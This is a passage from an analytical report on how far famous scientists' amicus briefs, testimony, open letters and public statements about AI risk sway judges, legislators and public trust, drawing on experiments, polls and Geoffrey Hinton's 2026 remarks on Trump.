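These studies are old, and the Court now receives far more briefs. The average case in Collins's data had about 1.2, while Mann and Fronk's *Assessing the Influence of Amici on Supreme Court Decision Making* (2022) counted 4,500 filings in 386 cases from the 2013 to 2018 terms, or nearly 12 per case. The pattern of success may have changed too. Kearney and Merrill found that having more briefs than the other side gave the clearest advantage in cases with just one or two briefs. Legalytics' *Curating Amicus Coalitions*, which covers the 2022 to 2024 terms, found that the side with more briefs tended to win only in cases that attracted many.

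Trial courts differ from the Supreme Court in more basic ways. In the period Kearney and Merrill discuss, the Supreme Court agreed to hear only about 4 percent of the cases it was asked to review, and it mostly decides questions of law. A trial judge takes whatever the parties file and often has to establish what happened, as in Musk's case. Judges on other appeals courts may find most amicus briefs unhelpful. Kearney and Merrill quote Richard Posner, then chief judge of a federal appeals court, who wrote after 16 years of reading them that the vast majority had not helped.

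None of the studies covers juries, which hear experts in person and don't decide cases from amicus briefs. We therefore can't use a two-point effect per brief to estimate the influence of Russell's day of testimony.

Judges in many states also have to win elections. Kane (2017), in *Lobbying Justice(s)?*, analysed more than 14,000 votes by state supreme court judges in three areas of law. Her results generally supported the idea that briefs inform judges about complex cases, but competitive elections significantly changed how judges responded to briefs in politically contentious areas. Florida's voters elect its trial judges, so this could matter for the state's suit against OpenAI, although Kane studied only state supreme courts.

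### An email about AI to every state legislator

Random assignment solves the problem that strong cases attract more support. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) used it to study how American state legislators respond to information about AI. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, the two political scientists worked with an AI think tank to email nearly every state legislative office in the country, more than 7,300 in all. They published their plan for the study in advance.

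Each office received one of six messages at random. The messages combined three kinds of content with two framings of AI, as a matter of economic and geopolitical competition or of ethics and social effects. Some offices received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a face recognition system misidentified him. Others received neutral, factual information with a fact sheet. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Every email also invited the legislator to a webinar on AI that December.

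An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the linked material, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control group, expert information increased engagement by 28 percent and stories increased it by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories were as effective as expertise. The framing made no difference either. A later article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), added that stories were as effective as expertise regardless of party.

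These increases are relative, so they may be smaller than they sound. If 10 percent of the control group engaged, for example, expert information would have raised engagement to 12.8 percent and stories to 13.4 percent.

Clicking on a link is also very different from voting for a bill. An assistant may do the clicking, and a legislator who attends a webinar may come away opposed to regulation. If one in ten of the extra offices in the example above changed its vote, the email would have changed about a fifth of a vote in a chamber of 80 members.

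The experiment therefore supports the agenda-setting theory more than theories of persuasion. It suggests that facts can get an office to look at AI, but that a good story works equally well. It does not measure the value of a scientist's reputation, because the think tank sent every message and the experiment never compared a famous expert with an unknown one. An email from a Nobel laureate might have done much better than either kind of message.

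Offices also engaged more in states that hadn't yet passed laws on AI and in legislatures with more staff and resources. This may partly explain why California was receptive to experts, since it had plenty of staff, although it was already passing AI laws by the time Li's group reported. Legislators have heard a great deal about AI since 2021, so an email about it would probably be less novel today.

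### Experiments that measured decisions

Other experiments measured more than clicks. Adam Zelizer worked for a caucus in the legislature of an unnamed Southern state and briefed about 75 legislators on real bills. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, he explained that he had prepared briefings on 16 bills and chosen four at random for each legislator, so he could compare legislators briefed on a bill with colleagues who weren't. His dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), presents the results as evidence that information affects the positions legislators take.

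Who supplies information seems to matter a great deal. In four experiments in two state legislatures, three lobbyists' expertise on bills had no detectable effect on legislators' public positions, but the same expertise did have an effect when a legislative staff member provided it. Legislators are evidently wary of people who want something from them, as Crawford and Sobel's model would predict. This may be one reason Li's appointed group left clearer traces in California's law than Hinton's letters did, although the governor's backing could also explain this.

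The strongest evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay for the results of studies and changed their beliefs when they heard them. They valued large studies more than small ones, so they gave some weight to the quality of the evidence.

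The other experiment concerned reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap way to collect more tax. The researchers invited mayors to an information session at a national convention, where they presented the evidence and handed out a printed summary. Columbia Business School reports that officials who attended were 33 percent more likely to have introduced reminders 15 to 24 months later. Hjort and colleagues give the increase as 10 percentage points. If both figures are right, about 30 percent of these municipalities would have sent reminders anyway, and the session raised this to about 40 percent.

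This is a large effect on actual policy from one meeting. But reminder letters are close to an ideal case, because they are simple, they bring in money and a mayor can introduce them without persuading a legislature. Rules for frontier AI impose costs on powerful companies, the evidence is disputed and well-known scientists are on both sides. The mayors were also responding to findings from completed evaluations, whereas Hinton mostly offers a judgment about something that hasn't happened yet. The closest equivalent in AI would be a safety test that has published results and that a single agency could adopt on its own authority.

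### Research on AI laws themselves

Studies of AI lawmaking so far have mostly looked for patterns instead of running experiments. *Looking through a policy window*, which examines American federal policy, credits advocates of AI ethics with "remarkable success" in drawing attention to social and ethical issues. But officials talked about these issues more than they changed direction, adding them to a traditional strategy built around economic and geopolitical goals.

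One study discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy*, a podcast on research into AI legislation, found that party control and the capacity of state institutions affect whether a state emphasises consumer protection or economic development. A researcher comparing states where famous scientists did and did not support AI bills would have to control for both factors, because scientists may put their effort into states where a bill already has a good chance of passing.

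In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025) used a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of AI laws to study how AI, which at first looked bipartisan, could become partisan. If it does, the 2021 finding that both parties responded alike may no longer hold, and a scientist's name might put off some legislators, as prominent liberal groups put off conservative justices. The survey reached fewer than 2 percent of state legislators and can't establish what caused their views.

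None of these studies isolates the effect of one famous scientist on a judge. Kearney and Merrill could estimate the Solicitor General's success because that office had filed in almost 900 cases. Russell testified once in Musk's case, and there was no second trial without him to compare it with. Experiments on legislators could attach a famous name to only some messages, but the ones described here did not.

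The outcomes researchers counted would also miss some of the influence that the case studies suggest is most likely. The court studies record who won, not whether a brief changed the reasoning in an opinion. Schiff and Schiff recorded clicks, so they couldn't have detected a scientist who privately persuaded a committee chair to keep a whistleblower clause. If Li's group had changed several sections of SB 53 without affecting whether it passed, a study of which bills become law would have recorded no effect.

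## Experiments and polls on public opinion and trust in scientists

Scientists can also influence officials through voters. The governors and attorneys general who dealt with OpenAI and the AI bills have to win elections, so a warning that persuades the public could affect their decisions even if they never read it. Researchers have tested parts of this idea with randomised survey experiments, and pollsters have tracked opinion on AI since before ChatGPT.

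### What warnings of catastrophe do to opinion

Gebru and Bender argued that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people (9,300 American and 1,500 British). Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

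The catastrophe headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rating rose by 0.28 in the first study and by 0.25 in the third, or about 6 to 7 percent of the scale's range. On the third study's 1 to 10 scale, the rise was 0.31 and was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all 69 were false, three or four would be likely to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance.

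Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In the third and largest study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Respondents in that study thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

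Readers can therefore worry about both, but this doesn't settle the complaint, because rating two concerns highly in a survey doesn't require the trade-offs that a legislature with limited time has to make. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, points out that the finding leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up, so nobody knows whether the small increase lasted a week.

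Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least mobilising theme and that jobs and children were the most. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want more public engagement with AI governance, so they studied which messages work in a campaign. Hinton could accept their results and still think that extinction is the thing to warn people about, because they didn't test whether the warnings are true or important.

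In another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about extinction raised people's sense of the risk most, but a hopeful message increased support for regulation more. The fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. A campaigner seeking regulation could therefore choose the wrong message by considering only how much each one frightens people.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports much larger shifts among people surveyed before and after a talk. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. But these people had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, and they started far above the 5 or 10 percent that is typical of AI researchers, though the questions weren't identical.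 Some may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted, which a before-and-after survey can't distinguish from persuasion.

### Changing the messenger

None of these experiments compared a scientist with anyone else. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) come closest in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, although they studied AI's energy use. They gave 2,142 Americans either a text about how AI could cut energy use in buildings, one about how AI's electricity demand could rival that of whole countries, or no text. Half of each text's readers saw it credited to scientists, and half to a news article. All participants then rated how AI would affect the environment, on a scale from -100 to 100.

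The warning lowered the answers by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from the news. The encouraging text raised them by about 20 points whichever source it came from. The messenger made a detectable difference to only one of many outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on home heating, by Hafner, Elmes and Read, that also found an effect of the content but not of the messenger.

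This is weak evidence against the credibility theory. The scientist was unnamed and wasn't described as a Nobel laureate. The news article described scientists' findings, so readers may have credited scientists either way. Hovland and Weiss found their gap between Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, which differ much more than a professor and a reporter covering the professor's work. Anyone can also look up and report electricity use, while estimating the chance that AI escapes human control depends much more on judgment. Readers who can't check a judgment have more reason to consider who made it.

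Meijuan Zhang's *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) describes a more direct test. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock social media post about a risk from AI. The post was attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, AI companies, governments and an AI system. Zhang released the answers without an analysis of which source people believed. About 106 people saw each source, so the experiment could reliably detect fairly large differences but would often miss small ones. Like Brodeur and colleagues, Zhang tested scientists as a category rather than as named individuals. No published experiment is known to have attributed the same warning to Hinton, Altman, a senator and an unknown researcher, though one would be easy to run.

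In the energy experiment, the warning moved beliefs about the environment by 29 points overall, but it raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points on a scale of the same length. Most respondents already leaned towards regulation, which left less room for support to rise. Still, a change in people's beliefs may not bring a similar change in their support for a law.

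### Telling people what scientists agree on

An open letter conveys, among other things, that many experts share a view. Researchers have studied messages about expert agreement most thoroughly for climate change. About 97 percent of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change, and much of the public underestimates that figure.

In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of 10,527 people that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message raised people's estimates of how many scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move an average person above roughly 68 percent of the control group. It changed people's own beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person above only 52 to 54 percent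 of the control group. It had no direct effect on support for public action.

A stronger version of the message, which added that 88 percent of experts consider climate change a crisis, worked no better. Both versions had larger effects on people who distrusted climate scientists or leaned right, probably because those people had more to learn. Over two-thirds of the participants had a university degree, so they weren't typical of their countries. But earlier reviews, mostly of American studies, had found much the same pattern of a large effect on perceived agreement among scientists and a small one on belief.

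Johnston and Ballard (2016) found that agreement among economists moved American opinion more on technical economic questions than on symbolic ones, where people had firmer commitments. This fits Boswell's expectation that expert backing matters less when a conflict is about values.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments in which messages about scientists' agreement indirectly increased support for AI research. The messages made people think more scientists agreed, and this was associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope, which were associated with more support. Only exposure to the messages was randomised, so the later steps are less certain. The messages were also about AI doing good, so the results may not apply to warnings.

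A more basic problem with copying the climate message for AI risk is that there is no 97 percent agreement among AI researchers to report. The closest result in the survey by Grace and colleagues is that about 70 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. A campaigner could truthfully say so, but that message is much milder than the statements Hinton signs.

Disagreement among scientists may also make people think less of them. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), an experiment with 2,545 Americans, tested whether people treat a message about scientific agreement as evidence about climate scientists as well as about the climate. People who learn that nearly all experts agree tend to rate the experts' skill more highly, and this accounted for up to about 40 percent of the message's effect on belief. The public mostly hears Hinton and LeCun contradicting each other, so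 the same reasoning could make both less persuasive.

### Polls before and after the 2023 letters

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited.

| When Pew asked | More concerned | More excited | What had happened since the previous poll |
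|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks earlier |
| July and August 2023 | 52% | 10% | GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's exit from Google, the extinction statement |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | Scientists took sides on SB 1047 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | Hinton's Nobel Prize, the first letter on OpenAI's restructuring |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came in the eight months that included both letters. The letters' effect is hard to separate from that of other events in those months, when millions of people used a chatbot for the first time, OpenAI released a much better model, and Altman told the Senate that AI needed regulation. Executives had also signed the extinction statement alongside Hinton, so even a study that isolated the statement's effect wouldn't show which signatures had produced it.

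No known national poll asked whether people had heard of the letters or of Hinton, but it is still possible to put a rough limit on the extinction statement's direct effect. Suppose that 20 percent of Americans had heard of the statement by August 2023. Since 38 percent of the public was already mostly concerned, about 62 percent of those who had heard of it could have changed their minds. If all of them had, concern would have risen by 12 points, but it rose by 14. At that level of awareness, the statement couldn't directly explain the full increase. It might also have raised concern indirectly, by prompting news stories that people remembered without remembering the scientists.

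The trend after 2023 is a little more informative. Hinton became much more famous between August 2024 and June 2025, but public concern stayed the same. If his warnings were steadily persuading the public, concern should have risen, unless most of the people open to persuasion were already concerned or something else was making others less worried.

Pew's question is about daily life, so a person could answer "concerned" while thinking of job applications or homework. Answers to questions closer to the letters' subject depend heavily on who is asked and how. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 70 percent of Americans in a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, agreed that AI risk should be a global priority, while about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in another survey. The research group Rethink Priorities found in 2023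 that 51 percent of Americans supported the pause and 25 percent opposed it. YouGov's polls had found support of 58 to 61 percent, and Rethink Priorities thought its own more neutral wording might explain the difference.

The public may have become worried about AI without scientists' warnings. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews earlier polls and reports that most Americans favour regulating AI. It also cites a comparison in which American voters rated society-wide risks from AI as more likely and more serious than AI experts did. If voters adopted the average expert's opinion, they would worry less. Hinton and Bengio are more worried than most of their colleagues, so their fame could push public opinion away from the field's average.

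By October 2025, 48.6 percent of Americans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7 percent thought it was that risky for the average American, according to *AI Topline 1* (2026), a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults. Any later rise in these figures will be even harder to attribute to scientists, because AI agents broke into real companies' systems in the summer of 2026 and several chief executives called for a slowdown soon afterwards.

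Surveying people just before and just after a statement's release can solve part of this problem. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a survey that asked 1,099 Americans between May and July 2023 about AI risk and about slowing AI development. The extinction statement came out on 30 May. If enough people answered shortly before that date, comparing them with people who answered shortly after it would rule out slow causes such as the spread of chatbots. It wouldn't show whether a change in opinion came from the scientists who signed, such as Hinton, or the company executives who signed, such as Altman.

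### What advocacy costs a scientist

Pielke worried that scientists who take sides erode the trust that makes people listen to them. The evidence on policy advocacy is mostly reassuring. Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans statements from a fictional climate scientist that ranged from reporting a finding to urging a particular policy. People found him about as credible when he called for action as when he only reported the science, and his advocacy did not lower their trust in climate scientists in general.

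The one exception was in Kotcher and colleagues' experiment, where the scientist lost credibility when he called for building more nuclear power plants. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?* summarizes this research as showing that scientists can recommend widely accepted measures, such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions, without losing credibility, but that some specific proposals are riskier. The details of a proposal may therefore matter more than whether a scientist makes one. Asking governments to take AI safety seriously is closer to the emissions message, and asking them to ban superintelligence is closer to the nuclear one.

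*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment with a similar result. Climate scientists who suggested education campaigns in newspaper articles were seen as more credible than those who only gave information, but this advantage disappeared if they recommended regulation.

Thürmer and colleagues then tested activism, which they distinguish from advocacy because it involves direct action such as protests. In their first study, 491 Americans read profiles of two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and one who spoke to the media and gave public lectures. Readers thought the activist was slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. In a second study, 636 people rated a scientist who had taken part in civil disobedience as less competent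 and more hypocritical than one who only taught and did research. They also trusted the activist's field slightly less.

These negative effects are small, and the design may exaggerate them. Each person read about both scientists, one after the other, which makes the difference between them easy to notice. Newspaper readers rarely read about an activist scientist and a similar non-activist side by side.

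The benefits may be small as well. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,856 Americans, some of whom read about an environmental scientist who endorsed or joined a protest against oil and gas drilling. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, reading about the scientist did not reduce support for drilling. If that also holds for AI, scientists who join protests or sign open letters may risk and gain little, at least with people who only read about it in passing.

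Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey in which 51 percent of Americans said scientists should take an active role in policy debates, including 67 percent of Democrats but only 35 percent of Republicans. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative but less politicized*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence. But opinions of AI scientists depended less on politics.

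### When *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden

Endorsing a politician damages trust much more. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president and criticised Donald Trump's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, surveyed 4,260 Americans the following summer. Half read a summary of the endorsement and saw a screenshot of it, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

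Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. These effects are very large for one short message, several times the size of any effect on belief in the climate experiments. Biden supporters' trust in the journal's knowledge rose by only 0.11, and their trust in its impartiality hardly changed.

Zhang also let participants request articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus, at a time when the Delta variant was spreading. In the control group, 37 percent of Trump supporters chose to read *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23 percent of those who had seen the endorsement. The loss of trust therefore affected whether people used *Nature* for medical information unrelated to voting.

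Zhang found hardly any evidence that *Nature*'s endorsement changed anyone's view of Biden or Trump, even on the subjects it covered, the pandemic and the use of science.

Trump supporters who saw the endorsement also trusted American scientists in general less, by 0.13 standard deviations for their knowledge and 0.16 for their impartiality. This loss of trust was between a sixth and a quarter as large as the loss for *Nature* itself, but it affected thousands of scientists who had endorsed nobody. The endorsement message had no detectable effect on whether people believed in human-caused climate change.

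The size of the effect depended on what people expected. Zhang had asked them beforehand how likely it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who thought an endorsement was not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure there had been one. This fits the information theory, because only the people who were surprised learned something new about the journal. A second study, described in The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides during an election*, also found that scientific journals' endorsements of Biden lowered trust in science, mostly among conservatives.

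### Policies, parties and litigants

When a scientist backs a policy, people who disagree can assume he made an honest mistake about what would work. If he backs a party or a candidate, he seems to be taking sides on taxes, abortion and everything else the two parties fight about, so listeners from the other party may wonder whether his scientific opinions are political too. Kotcher and colleagues tested support for policies, Zhang tested support for a party or candidate, and their results differ roughly as one would expect from this reasoning. But Kotcher and colleagues studied an imaginary professor and Zhang studied a famous journal during a pandemic, which could also explain the difference.

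No comparable experiment is known for scientists who back one side in a lawsuit. A litigant wants something for himself, such as money or a competitor's defeat, and the public may assume that his supporters want him to get it. Headline writers treated Hinton somewhat this way in December 2024, and by April 2025 he was stressing that the letter to the attorneys general did not involve Musk.

How much trust a scientist loses by supporting a lawsuit probably depends on who the litigant is. A scientist who backs a charity suing over a privacy breach might lose no more trust than one who backs a privacy bill. Helping Musk could reduce trust in a scientist both because he has a competing company and because he is a partisan figure. The OpenAI and Google researchers who supported Anthropic against the Defense Department were helping their employers' competitor, but they also opposed the Trump administration,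 which some of the public would see as taking a political side.

Expert witnesses are a special case because their job is to help the court rather than either side. Russell told jurors about AI but did not tell them that Musk deserved to be awarded money. Newspaper readers may not notice that distinction, especially if the article mentions Russell's hourly fee.

### Hinton's attack on Trump

On 13 October 2026 The Guardian published an interview in which Hinton called President Trump "a corrupt, senile felon". Constantin reports that Hinton also said Trump's use of the word "superintelligence" showed that Trump understood "almost nothing" about AI. Hinton criticised Trump's opposition to government safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Geoffrey Hinton Says Trump Knows 'Almost Nothing' About AI* (2026). He also rejected the idea that technology companies should regulate themselves, according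 to Federalna's *Kum umjetne inteligencije* (2026), a Bosnian report on the interview.

Hinton's call for safeguards is policy advocacy, which should do little harm to public trust in him. He is also well qualified to judge whether the president understands AI. But nothing in his career gives him special knowledge of whether Trump is corrupt or senile. That claim was the furthest from his expertise, and Common Dreams put it in the headline of *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* (2026).

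If Zhang's findings carry over, the remarks made many Trump supporters trust Hinton less, did little to raise trust in him among Trump's opponents and changed almost nobody's opinion of Trump. The effect may have been weaker than the one Zhang found, because *Nature* had a reputation for impartiality to lose, whereas Hinton had been campaigning for more than three years. People who already took him for an opponent of Trump would also have learned little from the remarks. But the effect may have been stronger because Hinton insulted Trump, whereas *Nature* criticised Trump's record in the measured language of an editorial.

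There is also still some bipartisan trust on AI that could be damaged. AI "has not become a strongly polarizing political issue" in advanced democracies, write Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why. A year earlier, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice had both supported the call to prohibit superintelligence. A Republican who had been willing to listen to Hinton on AI now had a reason unrelated to AI to stop listening.

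The letter from more than 400 scientists on containing AI models came out on the same day, with Hinton among the signatories. Going by Zhang's figures for scientists in general, the other signatories would lose much less trust than Hinton, if they lost any. A bigger worry for them, which opinion polls can't measure, might be the American president's reaction. They wanted governments to set up an international body, and Hinton had just insulted the president of the country whose companies build most of the leading models.

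The interview made news as far away as Bosnia, so Hinton may have gained attention in exchange, as the agenda-setting theory would predict. He may also have thought the remarks were worth making regardless of their effect on his influence.

No known poll measured trust in Hinton before and after the interview. Even if one had found a fall among Republicans that autumn, the interview would not be the only possible cause, because Jensen Huang had attacked Hinton's predictions on a New York Times podcast three weeks before it.
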